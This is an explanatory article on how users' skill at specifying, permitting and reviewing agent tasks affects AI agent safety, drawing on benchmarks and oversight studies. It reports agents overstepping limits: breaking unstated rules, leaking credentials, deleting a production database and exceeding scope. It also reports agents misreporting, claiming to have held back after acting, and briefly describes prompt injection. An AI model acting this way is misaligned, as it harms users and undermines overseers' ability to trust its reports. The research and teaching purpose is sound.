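# User competence and the safe deployment of AI agents

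## What the user contributes to an agent's safety

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as files, browsers, email or databases. Its user gives it a task and then has to supervise the work or accept the result. Part of the agent's safety therefore depends on how well the user specifies the task, sets permissions, notices misunderstandings and finds errors. User competence means demonstrated skill in these activities, which is different from confidence or hours of use.

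A person reads a chatbot's answer before acting on it, and so has a chance to catch a mistake before it does any damage. An agent takes the actions itself. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), published by Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes a loop in which the agent makes a plan, takes a step, looks at the result and revises the plan, until it has finished or needs to ask a person something. Suppose a user asks an agent to enter the receipts from a business trip into the company's expense system. The agent transcribes each photo, extracts the amount and the vendor, categorises the expense and submits it. If the system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may pause and ask whether it should fetch the expense policy from a shared drive before trying again. But if the agent misreads a receipt, it submits the wrong amount, and it may file a dozen more claims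 before anyone checks.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that the same model is often more likely to comply with harmful requests when it runs as an agent than when it runs as a chatbot. It also describes agents as spreading quickly while safety practices around them remain immature, with a growing number of incidents involving misuse and user safety.

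### Who controls what

The developer is the company that builds the model or the agent product. The deployer is the organisation that puts an agent into use and decides who may use it and with what access. In the expenses example, the deployer is the employer and the user is the employee with the receipts. Sometimes one person is both deployer and user. A freelance programmer who installs a coding agent on a laptop makes the deployer's decisions too, perhaps without noticing, and nobody else will have thought about which folders the agent can reach.

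Anthropic divides an agent into four components, and control over them is spread across these parties. The developer supplies the model. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) defines the harness as the software scaffolding that turns a model into a working agent. The harness manages the model's context, holds the guardrails and determines when the agent asks the user. A harness for expense claims might contain a rule against submitting anything without confirmation. Tools are the services the agent can operate, such as a calendar or the expense system. The environment is where the agent runs and what it can reach from there. A work laptop inside a company network exposes different data from a personal phone.

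A good model does not make up for bad choices about the other components. Anthropic's example is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will process, such as an email telling it to forward the last ten messages to a stranger. The company trains its models to recognise such text, monitors traffic and hires outside testers to attack its systems. It concedes that even together these defences are no guarantee, so it leaves part of the work to deployers and users, asking customers to think carefully about which tools, data and permissions they grant.

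Those grants also affect how bad an error can be. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) singles out three features of the place where an AI system operates: the criticality of the systems it touches, its access to channels through which it can affect the world, and its permissions to take particular actions. The report discusses these features in relation to loss of control over advanced AI, but they also matter for ordinary mistakes. A misplaced decimal point that would be a nuisance in a draft spreadsheet causes a financial loss in a payment run that the agent has authority to execute.

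### The arithmetic of several safeguards

Safety engineers use the term defence in depth for the practice of stacking protections so that safety survives the failure of some of them. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, explain it with the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model. Each protection is a slice with holes in it, and an accident normally happens only when the holes line up. The user of an agent is one slice. A simple formula shows how much that slice is worth:

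harm rate = p(1 − u)(1 − s)

Here p is the rate at which the agent makes harmful errors, u is the share of those errors the user catches, and s is the share of the rest that other safeguards stop. These safeguards might be a block on certain actions, a second model that reviews the agent's work, or a colleague who has to sign off.

In a hypothetical example, an agent makes harmful errors in 2% of 1,000 tasks, or 20 errors. A user who catches 40% of them stops 8 and misses 12. All 12 lead to harmful outcomes if there are no other safeguards, but only 1.2 do if other safeguards stop 90% of them.

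If the user improves from catching 40% to catching 70%, harmful outcomes fall from 12 to 6 in the unprotected set-up and from 1.2 to 0.6 in the protected one. Both numbers halve, but the improvement prevents ten times as many harms in the unprotected set-up. User competence therefore matters most when the deployer has added few safeguards, as in the case of the freelancer with the laptop. If the user checks nothing and the safeguards stay in place, 2 harmful outcomes remain, compared with 1.2 when the user catches 40%. The safeguards prevent far more harm than the user does in this example, but the numbers are invented, and a sharper user with weaker safeguards would reverse the ranking. Researchers can measure u by planting errors in an agent's work and counting how many the user finds.

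The formula is a simplification, because the user affects p and s as well as u. A vague instruction raises p by giving the agent more ways to go wrong, and the permissions the user sets are among the safeguards that make up s. The formula also counts harms without weighting them by severity, so a deleted database counts the same as a misfiled receipt.

### When safeguards fail together

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the general rule behind such products. If the layers fail independently, the chance that an attack succeeds is the product of the chances that each layer misses it. The result depends heavily on that independence. Dung and Mai imagine ten protections that each fail one time in ten. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, but one time in ten if they are perfectly correlated, because nine of the protections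 then add nothing.

For agents, s is easy to mismeasure. It is the share of errors the other safeguards stop among those the user has already missed, and the formula is true by definition when s is measured that way. But a deployer is more likely to test the safeguards on a general batch of errors, find that they stop 90%, and use that figure as s. This is valid only if the errors the user misses are no harder for the other safeguards to stop than the errors the user catches.

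There is good reason to doubt that safeguards fail independently when the same user configured them. Suppose a user does not know that a certain folder holds the only copy of a client's records. The user will not put it on the list of folders the agent must not delete from. Because of the same gap in knowledge, the user will also see no cause for alarm when the agent reports that it has tidied the folder.

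Specialists in human reliability analysis, who estimate how often operators of plants such as nuclear power stations make mistakes, have studied this pattern for decades. Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh (2026), in *Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis*, describe two human failures that share a cause: the same confusing procedure, the same deficiency in training, the same mistaken picture of the plant. The first failure need not bring about the second. It is evidence that the shared cause is present, and so it raises the probability of the second. If Z is the shared factor, then

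P(B fails | A fails) = Σ P(B fails | Z = z) × P(Z = z | A fails), summed over the possible states z.

In the invented example, let Z be the kind of user. Half the tasks go to practised users, who catch 60% of harmful errors and set up safeguards that stop 98%. The other half go to novices, who catch 20% and whose safeguards stop 82%. The averages are still 40% and 90%, so a deployer looking only at averages would again predict 1.2 harmful outcomes. But novices miss 8 of the 12 errors that get past users, so the probability that the user is a novice rises from one half to two thirds when an error is missed. The safeguards therefore miss 12.7% of those 12 errors rather than 10%, and about 1.5 harmful outcomes remain, nearly all from novices' tasks.

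Cheng and colleagues also describe a more direct link, in which an early failure worsens the conditions for what comes next by adding stress or using up time. A user who has let one bad change through may later have to sort out its consequences with less time before a deadline.

It is hard to say how much linkage could change the result, but an older engineering method gives a rough idea. The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), a handbook method from 1983, sorts pairs of human actions into five levels of dependence. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) reduces its five equations to one. If k is the probability that the second action fails independently of the first, and a is the degree of dependence, then the probability that the second fails once the first has failed is a + (1 − a)k. Setting k to the safeguards'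 10% miss rate gives the following.

| Dependence | Degree a | Safeguards' miss rate after the user has missed the error | Harmful outcomes per 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0% | 10% | 1.2 |
| Low | 5% | 14.5% | 1.7 |
| Moderate | 14.3% | 22.9% | 2.7 |
| High | 50% | 55% | 6.6 |
| Complete | 100% | 100% | 12 |

These figures are only illustrative. The equations describe successive human actions, not software controls, and the handbook's degrees of dependence have no documented basis. Yang and Park tried to estimate them from student operators on a nuclear plant simulator and obtained values between about 20% and 100% for eight pairs of actions. Each value is based on 12 to 16 trials and one or two joint failures, and the list includes only pairs with a joint failure, which biases it towards strong dependence. The table still shows how quickly the benefit of a second layer can shrink.

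Safeguards can fail together even when the user has done nothing to link them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) concerns software projects in which AI models write the code, defend it and test it. Models with similar training share blind spots, so one tends to overlook the flaws another introduces. The paper cites an experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus in which five coding agents, running on 23 models, produced 48 programs from a single specification. The programs' failures overlapped substantially. A second agent that reviews the first therefore gives less protection than one would expect from its score when tested alone.

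Dung and Mai conclude that, among techniques for making AI models safe, one that fails in different conditions from the others can deserve priority over one that fails less often but in the same conditions as the others. By the same reasoning, a limit that the deployer sets and the user cannot loosen by mistake is worth more than a user-configured limit with the same average score.

### What overseeing an agent involves

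The formula reduces the user's supervision to one number, the share of errors caught. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) examines what people do to supervise agents. In July and August 2025, the researchers held interviews of about an hour each with 17 programmers who used coding agents at work. They recruited the programmers through professional contacts and referrals, and twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Thirteen had programmed for seven years or more, and twelve used agents daily. The researchers found four forms of oversight work, but they acknowledge that this division partly reflects their questions, which covered what people did before, during and after a run.

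Some of the user's work is setting controls before handing over a task. Programmers adjusted the agent's settings, wrote standing instructions about the project, or listed things it must never delete. Their effort varied a great deal. One spent a long time on configuration, while another used the default mode and said, "I have not messed around with the configurations too much." A third used an agent that another team in the company had set up, and did not know who had chosen the model.

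Programmers next drafted a plan with the agent, corrected it, and split the task into pieces small enough to test separately. Some wrote the crucial lines of code themselves to show the agent what they wanted. One had learned "as a hard lesson" not to leave the agent alone with a project, because it would make an important technical decision in one place and a conflicting one hours later.

Most of the programmers never made a point of reading the agent's reasoning as it worked, and those who looked at the logs mostly skimmed them. The researchers guess that the tasks were too short to need monitoring, since those on production software typically ran for between a few dozen seconds and a minute. This finding is therefore the least likely to hold for agents that work for hours.

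The programmers talked most about reviewing the agent's work afterwards. One read and approved every line. Others found this hard to sustain because there was so much code, they had not written it, and each correction by the agent could change something else and force them to start again. They instead treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was right, and relied on a quick look. One gave the same prompt to two agents and felt surer when they agreed, but the research on shared blind spots is evidence against relying on such agreement. Tests written by the agent carry a similar risk, because the same misreading of the task can affect both the code and the tests.

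Control in advance and joint planning both happen before there is any error to catch, so counting only the errors a user finds at the end would miss them. The interviews show that people do both, at least in one well-resourced part of the software industry, but they don't measure how many errors each prevents. The researchers expect less experienced people to struggle more.

An instruction is underspecified when it leaves out or blurs something the agent needs to know, so that several different actions would fit it. One programmer gave the example of a trip from X to Y with a stop at T for a break. An agent may write code that only stops at T, when the programmer wanted a setting for how long the stop should last. The programmers also reported that plans with little detail led agents to overlook constraints, the parts of an instruction that limit what the agent may do or touch.

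Overtrust is relying on a system more than its reliability in the case at hand justifies, and undertrust is relying on it less. The same degree of reliance may be sensible for a throwaway prototype and reckless for a billing system.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, even against available evidence. Qadir and Mumtaz (2026), in *The Psychology of Learning from Machines*, distinguish two resulting errors: missing an event because the automation failed to signal it, and carrying out a wrong recommendation. They contrast this bias with algorithm aversion, in which people lose confidence faster in a machine than in a human they see make the same mistake. One programmer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues usually trusted the model when it used a software library the programmer didn't know, because they had no basis for disagreeing.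 Another had shipped a feature in a programming language that was new to them a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that the code "looked legit".

### Supervisors of earlier machines

Engineers faced the problem of supervising automated work long before AI agents existed. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) deals mainly with process plants, with some examples from flight decks. A designer who thinks the human operator is unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves the operator the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. In practice, those tasks are watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

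Physical skill deteriorates without use, so an experienced operator who has spent months monitoring an automated process may handle the controls like a beginner. Knowledge also becomes harder to recall quickly when it is rarely used. Yet operators usually have to take over when something is wrong with the process, which requires more skill than usual. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

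Even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If the company installed the computer because it decides faster and better than a person, the operator cannot check in real time that its decisions are correct and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. Bainbridge called this monitoring "an impossible task". The last irony in the paper is that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human intervention, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

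The parallel with agents is close but incomplete. Bainbridge thought people were impressive problem solvers when not under time pressure, and a user who reviews finished work often has time that a control-room operator lacks. But the agent's user may be worse off in another way, because a programmer working in a new language never had the skill that the plant operator once had and lost.

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) introduced terms for problems in how people use automation. Misuse is overreliance, which leads people to monitor automation poorly and make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation that would have helped. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) illustrates misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. It illustrates disuse with paper mills, where some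 operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined their potential benefits.

False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of them to designers who ignore how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose a warning system flags 90% of an agent's harmful errors and wrongly flags 10% of its sound work. In 1,000 tasks with 20 harmful errors, it gives 18 true warnings and 98 false ones. A user who sees more than five false warnings for every true one will be tempted to dismiss them all or switch the system off, and then u and s both fall.

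Parasuraman and Riley also used the term "abuse" for designers' and managers' decisions to automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance, so that the operator's role becomes a by-product of the automation. Such abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. An employer that gives staff an agent with broad permissions and frequent false warnings helps cause the careless approvals that follow, which is one reason blame for them is open to dispute.

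## Writing the instruction: goal, context and constraints

A user starts supervising an agent when wording the task. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides an instruction into three parts. The goal is the result the user wants, including what to deliver and how to tell when the job is finished. The context is the information the agent needs to produce that result, such as the people concerned, the files to use and the place to submit the work. The constraints are the limits on the agent's work, including which actions and data are off limits, what must stay as it is, and what needs approval first.

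The goal, context and constraints of an instruction can each be ambiguous, meaning open to several reasonable readings, or missing. Suppose an employee wants to give an agent this instruction: "Write a one-page summary of March sales for the board. Use the final figures in the finance folder. Don't open the payroll files, and send nothing until I have read it." Any of the three parts can have either fault, so the instruction can go wrong in six ways.

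| Part | Ambiguous | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Do something on March sales for the board." The agent might write a summary, build slides or fill in a spreadsheet. | "The final March figures are in the finance folder." The agent knows where to look but not what to make. |
| Context | "Use the latest figures." The folder holds the final version and a draft that someone saved a day later. | The employee asks for the summary and names no source. |
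| Constraints | "Don't open anything sensitive." Payroll clearly counts, but the customer list may or may not. | The employee mentions neither the payroll files nor sending. |

How much a gap in an instruction matters depends on the situation. An instruction to use "the latest figures" does no harm if the folder holds only one file. She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, distinguish ambiguity, which is a property of the language, from underspecification, which also depends on what else the agent can find out. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to "handle" a request and the agent pays overdue tickets, although the user might have wanted it to reject the request or only report it.

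Better instructions do not prevent every mistake. In another of their examples, the user asks the agent to "request $30" from Daniel, and the agent sends him $30 instead. The instruction was clear but the agent chose the wrong tool, so only a later check could have caught the error.

### What each gap costs

Huang and colleagues measured the harm from each gap separately. They adapted 48 tasks from two benchmarks, including setting directory permissions, transcribing audio and reporting on access logs. For each task they wrote one complete instruction and six weakened ones, which match the six cells of the table above. Five models (two from DeepSeek, two from OpenAI, and GLM-5.3) each worked in four harnesses, with three runs per instruction and a five-minute limit per run. That makes 20,160 runs.

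Every run received two scores, completion and compliance, and had to pass both to count as a success. Completion means the agent produced the required result and took the required steps. Compliance means the log of its actions shows no breach of the restrictions in the complete instruction. An agent that sets the correct directory permissions after opening a forbidden credentials file completes the task but fails on compliance.

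| Instruction | Completion | Compliance | Success | Tokens per run (thousands) | Runs in which the agent asked the user something | Estimated success if the user had answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | 107 | – | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 127 | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 120 | 31.8% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 181 | 11.7% | 34.4% |
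| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 166 | 15.6% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 126 | 5.8% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 138 | 4.9% | 3.2% |

An unclear goal mostly stopped agents from completing the task. Unclear context was nearly as harmful, and it led agents to use the most tokens, the units of text that a model processes and that users typically pay for. Huang and colleagues think the agents used them to locate and compare possible sources. Even with complete instructions, agents failed in almost a quarter of the runs, nearly always because they did not complete the task. Success with complete instructions was also a poor predictor of success with the six weakened ones. The two OpenAI models had the highest success with complete instructions and the lowest, on average, with the weakened ones.

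Missing constraints produced a different kind of failure. Agents completed 77.5% of the runs, slightly more than with complete instructions, but they broke a restriction in every completed run. This failure is more dangerous than an unusable result, after which the user knows to try again. A correct report gives the user no reason to look further, and the only trace of the breach is in a log that most users will never open. If the user checks only the result, then u, the share of errors caught in the previous section's formula, is zero for these errors.

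Unclear goals can also lead to work that looks finished. Huang and colleagues looked more closely at the logs of GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness. With ambiguous goals, it left about 64% of tasks incomplete without breaking a restriction, yet the expected final action was missing from only about 26% of runs. In many of the incomplete runs, then, the agent must have submitted something that failed the checks or skipped a required step. A user can still see that they got a spreadsheet instead of the summary they asked for, but they can't tell from a correct summary that the agent read the payroll files while producing it.

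### What answers to the agent's questions would recover

Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment, so the last column of the table is an estimate. Huang and colleagues took each run in which the agent asked something and replaced its outcome with the average for the same task, model and harness under complete instructions:

estimated outcome = (1 − C)J + CF

C is 1 if the agent asked and 0 if not, J is the observed success of the run, and F is the average success with complete instructions. When the goal was missing, agents asked in 31.8% of runs, and answers would have raised success from 12.5% to 36.6%. When constraints were missing, agents asked in 4.9% of runs, and answers would have raised success from zero to 3.2%.

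Agents rarely asked about constraints, though an estimated 64.8% of the runs in which they did would have succeeded if the user had answered. A missing goal leaves an obvious gap in the instructions, but an agent that nobody has warned about the payroll files can still finish its task. The user therefore can't count on the agent to ask about a forgotten prohibition.

The estimates are optimistic because they assume that the user's answer supplies everything missing and that the agent then behaves as if it had known from the start. They also leave out any breach the agent committed before it asked.

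Missing information led to lower observed success than ambiguous information for all three parts. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, found signs of the opposite when they removed details from tasks in different ways and gave the tasks to one model, Gemini 3 Flash. A vague phrase such as "the file" could be especially harmful because it led the model to make a confident wrong guess, while a missing detail might prompt a question. The two results are compatible, at least for goals, because estimated success is higher with a missing goal (36.6%) than with an ambiguous one (31.6%) once the estimate allows for answers. A user who doesn't know which file is right would probably do better to say so in the instruction than to use a vague phrase.

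### How far to trust these figures

Huang and colleagues scored the agents against rules that some of the instructions never mentioned. This fairly measures how much an omission harms the user, who wanted the rules followed whether or not they were written down, but it is a poor basis for blaming the agent.

The instructions with missing constraints also encouraged agents to break the omitted rules. In a task about scheduling a meeting, the complete version prohibited access to protected profiles and "validation packets", and the tool descriptions warned that these exposed account details and credentials. The weakened version dropped the prohibition and the warnings, and told the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". An agent that followed this suggestion broke the hidden rule. Such suggestions probably contributed to the zero success rate across 20 combinations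 of model and harness. The tasks were synthetic and ran in small simulated environments without real users, so the ranking of the gaps deserves more confidence than the percentages.

A narrower experiment found a smaller effect. Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave coding agents pairs of harmless tasks that differed only in whether the prompt stated what the user had authorised. Removing that statement raised the rate of unauthorised actions by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from 0.0% to 17.1%. Across the models they compared, the increase was between 11.9 and 17.2 percentage points. They had selected tasks that were good at revealing such behaviour, so 17.1% is not an estimate for ordinary work, but the comparison does isolate a large effect from stating limits.

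*SNARE* (2026), a benchmark built to elicit the same behaviour, found it in about one in five harmless coding tasks. One prompt was only a request to migrate an old database to a new structure, and all four combinations of agent and model that received it leaked production credentials. Someone writing such a request is thinking about the database and has no particular reason to mention passwords.

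### Naming the exact target

The context includes what the agent is to act on, and a mistake about this can do damage. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied such mistakes in DevOps, the work of releasing software and keeping its servers running. They cite a 2026 incident at the software company PocketOS, where an agent was reportedly working on a task in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing. The agent deleted the company's production database and backups, which disrupted the car-rental businesses that relied on them. According to Ji and colleagues, the instruction had not confined the agent to staging.

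Their benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 kinds of task, such as deleting old branches of code, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. Each one draws on a documented incident, security flaw or tool behaviour. For each task they wrote 32 instructions by varying three things:

- how clearly the instruction stated the intended action, on four levels;
- how precisely it identified the object, on four levels;
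- whether it placed the operation on a contained system or on a shared or production one.

The wording of the instructions varied while the simulated environment stayed the same. Five combinations of model and harness received all 2,208 instructions, with approval requests switched off. A program compared the system's state before and after each run and counted a safe success only if the agent had performed the intended action and nothing more.

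The agents touched the wrong object or exceeded the necessary scope in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs, depending on the combination. In many runs they took no action. Counting only the runs in which they acted, the share was 55.8% to 67.8%.

How precisely the instruction identified the target made the greatest difference. When it named one object exactly, agents succeeded safely in 67.9% of the runs in which they acted and hit a wrong target in 9.6%. When it used a phrase that fitted several objects, such as "the old one", safe successes fell to 8.6% and wrong targets rose to 75.1%. Vagueness about the intended action did less harm, lowering safe successes from 50.9% to 29.4%. Agents could often work out a loosely worded request if only one object fitted it.

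Signs of danger in the instruction had almost no effect on whether agents acted. They did so in 65.5% of runs on a contained system and 64.0% on a shared or production one. A warning such as "careful, this is the live system" is therefore unlikely to help much on its own. It is better to name the object and say how far the operation may go, because even when the target was exactly named, agents exceeded the scope in 31.4% of the runs in which they acted on it.

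Ji and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-V4. These are not the strongest models now available, and stronger ones may guess better. The study also accepted only one action per task as correct, so it may have penalized a few defensible alternatives. Neither limitation accounts for the contrast between exact and vague targets, because the study gave both kinds of instruction to the same models and scored them the same way.

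### Questions for research agents

A vague question to a research agent, which searches for sources and writes a report with citations, can produce a misleading answer even if no data is deleted. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, first studied what real users leave out. For two weeks, three junior researchers put questions from their own work to a research agent and reworded them until the answer satisfied them. In 176 of 203 cases, the final wording contained information missing from the first. Of these 176 first versions, 45% lacked scope (such as a period, place or population), 37% lacked a precise technical term, and 33% lacked preferences about the answer (such as criteria or format). The sample was small, and all three researchers worked in engineering, computing or construction science.

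Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of detail from questions in three existing benchmarks, gave both versions to three research agents, and had another model score how well each answer met the needs expressed in the original question. On the benchmark with the most questions, the agents averaged between 0.61 and 0.84 out of 1 on the complete questions. Removing the scope lowered the averages to between 0.47 and 0.68, and blurring the technical terms lowered them to between 0.45 and 0.62. Removing preferences had a smaller effect. When every kind of detail was removed, the averages fell to between 0.22 and 0.33.

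Wen and colleagues found no significant change in the share of cited documents that supported the claims attached to them. A user who checks the references may therefore not notice that the report answers a different question. One original question was about inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, as a treatment for bleeding after tonsil surgery. When the mention of surgery was removed, the report shifted towards patients who cough up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. The agents gave little warning of this drift. Even with every kind of detail removed, they asked for clarification in between 0.2% and 18.1% of runs.

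Part of the drop follows from the method. Removing a question's scope often leaves a valid broader question, which the agent may have answered well. Pu and colleagues excluded such cases. If "find me all users between 18 and 34" becomes "find me all users", the result is a new task, and the agent cannot know that anything is missing. Some omissions are also harmless. When Wen and colleagues replaced "sodium hydroxide" with "a base" and "zeolite" with "a mineral adsorbent", the agent still discussed the right materials and its score went up.

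### A vague request rewritten

The office manager of a furniture retailer might tell an agent with access to the sales database to "clean up the old customer records". Cleaning up could mean deleting records, archiving them, merging duplicates or correcting addresses. "Old" could describe the account, the last order or the address. A safer brief might read as follows.

| Part | Wording | What it prevents |
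|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Set the status to 'archived' for every customer whose last order was before 1 January 2019." | The agent deletes or merges records, or invents its own meaning of "old". |
| Sources | "Use the customer and order tables in the live sales database. Ignore the spreadsheets in the shared folder, which are out of date." | The agent works from an old export and archives people who have ordered since. |
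| Forbidden actions | "Delete nothing and change no other field. Leave out anyone with an unpaid invoice or an open complaint. Don't open payment details or email anyone." | The company loses data, forgets a debt or a dispute, exposes card numbers or sends messages it can't take back. |
| Approval point | "Before you change anything, show me the number of matching customers and the full list. Wait for my approval, which covers that list only." | A misreading reaches the database before the manager has seen it, or the agent treats one approval as covering later additions. |
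| Stopping rule | "Stop and tell me if more than 2,000 customers match, if any customer has no order date, or if you need access you don't have. When the approved list is done, stop." | The agent carries on after the data have contradicted the manager's expectations, looks for a way round a block, or starts tidying other tables. |
| Test of completion | "Every customer on the approved list is archived, the total number of customers is the same as before, and nothing else differs from last night's backup. Report the counts." | The manager has only the agent's word that the job is done. |

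Writing the brief reveals problems that were easy to miss in the short request. The manager could easily have written "move the old records to the archive and delete nothing", which contradicts itself because moving a record deletes it from the live table. Changing a status field avoids the conflict and is easy to reverse. The goal also doesn't cover people who opened an account but never bought anything. The manager may not have thought of them, but the stopping rule requires the agent to ask what to do.

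The figure of 2,000 in the brief is based on how many matches the manager expects. If the manager expects about 1,500 and the agent finds 9,000, one of them has misunderstood something. A colleague can confirm that the task is complete by inspecting the counts and the backup, without relying on the agent's report.

This brief is long for a small task, and a task such as renaming a photo doesn't need an approval point. For someone short of time, Huang and colleagues recommend stating the constraints first, then the result, then the inputs, and adding a stopping rule for searches if cost or speed matters. They derive this order from their results but have not tested it as advice, and the brief above is also untested. The agent may fail to follow the brief's written approval point, so a setting that blocks changes until the user approves them gives stronger protection.

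### Limits that nobody thinks to state

No one can list every constraint. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a person who asks an agent to turn on Do Not Disturb during a medical appointment. The person may still want calls from emergency contacts to come through but would never think to say so. Human assistants use common sense to fill such gaps, and to some extent models do too.

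In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often models meet requirements that the prompt leaves out. They drew up 60 requirements for three writing tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. That figure was 70.7% for format requirements but only 22.9% for requirements that apply under certain conditions, such as a weather warning that a travel adviser should give only when the weather calls for it. Many safety constraints are also conditional, including the exception for customers with an open complaint.

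Listing every requirement can make a model miss a larger share of them. The models met an average of 98.7% of requirements when each was given alone, but GPT-4o met only 85.0% when the prompt contained 19. If the misses were independent, GPT-4o would satisfy all 19 in less than 5% of its answers (0.85¹⁹). GPT-4o is an old model and these were writing tasks, so the figures are weak evidence of how many requirements a current agent can follow at once.

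The user therefore has to choose. Pu and colleagues used a simple formula to rank the details in a task:

priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

Criticality is how likely the task is to fail without the detail, and guessability is how easily the agent could infer it. Each takes the value 0, 0.5 or 1. The ranking was designed to select details for removal, but it can also help a user decide what to write. For safety, it makes sense to score criticality by the harm a breach would do, with irreversible harm scoring highest. The exception for open complaints then scores 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, because a wrong guess would be harmful and the agent can't infer the exception from the request. "Delete nothing" might score 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5, since the agent could partly infer it from the word "archived". A request for a tidy layout scores zero if the agent would produce one anyway.

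By this reasoning, the first constraints to state are local exceptions that the agent could not discover. The next are limits on actions that nobody can undo, such as deletions, payments and messages to outsiders, followed by limits on data that the task does not require.

Telling an agent to be careful is a weak substitute for setting specific limits. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested agents in 328 simulated situations where a risky action was close at hand. Adding safety guidelines to the prompt raised the share of fully safe responses from 18.3% to 55.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 9.1% to 53.6% for GPT-4o. Almost half of the responses were still not fully safe, even though the models recognised more than 98% of the same risks when asked about them in the abstract. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

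Some limits belong in standing permissions, which the user or deployer sets once, rather than in the instruction. These are limits that are the same for every task, that would lead to serious harm if broken, and that software can check without understanding the job, such as bans on opening payroll files or making payments. A person who has to retype such rules for every task will eventually forget one, and agents rarely ask about a missing constraint. In the furniture retailer's case, standing permissions could block deletions, outgoing email and access to payment details. The brief would still have to mention unpaid invoices and open complaints, because those exceptions apply to this job and perhaps to no other.

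## Noticing misunderstandings before the agent acts on them

A misunderstanding begins when the agent takes an instruction to mean something the user didn't intend, and neither notices. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "Clean up my Gmail", which could mean archiving, deleting or unsubscribing. The agent picks one meaning and bases every later step on it. Rereading the instruction rarely helps, because the user already has the intended meaning in mind.

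The best time to catch an error is before the first irreversible action. In one test task, a user wanted to cancel a flight and rebook, but the conditions for the new booking contradicted each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction.

### What agents do when they should ask

A clarification request is a question the agent asks the user before acting on an unclear instruction. To test how reliably agents hold back when they should, Liu and colleagues built 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. In each pair, one task was sound and the other contained a single reason not to go ahead, such as a missing detail, an ambiguous action or a tool that always failed. When the action was ambiguous, the agent had tools for at least two of the possible readings. An agent scored on a pair only if it went ahead with the sound task and, on the flawed one, asked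 a question or refused instead of acting. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero.

The 17 models scored on 45.7% of pairs on average, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored on 59.5%. The models passed 80.6% of the sound tasks but only 59.1% of the flawed ones. They averaged about 39% on ambiguous actions and about 51% on missing details. They were about as likely to ask or refuse when a flawed task involved a change (63.0%) as when it only called for a report (62.0%), so a user can't assume that higher stakes will prompt a question.

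In 19.7% of runs on flawed tasks, the agent went ahead. In another 17.8%, it did not take the risky action but never told the user that anything was wrong. That outcome is harmless, but the user can wrongly conclude that the wording was clear, and the same words may lead to a deletion next time. In 2.6% of runs, the agent acted and then told the user it had held back.

Each model attempted each task only once, so the results have a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points either way. The gap between sound and flawed tasks is much larger than that. Newer models have since replaced several of those tested.

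Li, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ClarEval*, studied how agents go wrong when they face an unclear programming task. They took 750 problems and used GPT-4o to write three vaguer versions of each, one without the goal, one without key constraints and one with an everyday word in place of a precise term. Eleven agents received these 2,250 tasks with an instruction to ask rather than guess, and a scripted user answered their questions. Reading through the failures on ambiguous terms, Li and colleagues found three kinds:

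- **Silent assumption.** The agent writes code for the likeliest reading and doesn't mention that there were others.
- **Generic question.** The agent asks something like "Can you provide more details?", which gives the user no idea what is missing.
- **Invented constraint.** The agent makes up a condition, such as "I will assume the data is sorted", and carries on.

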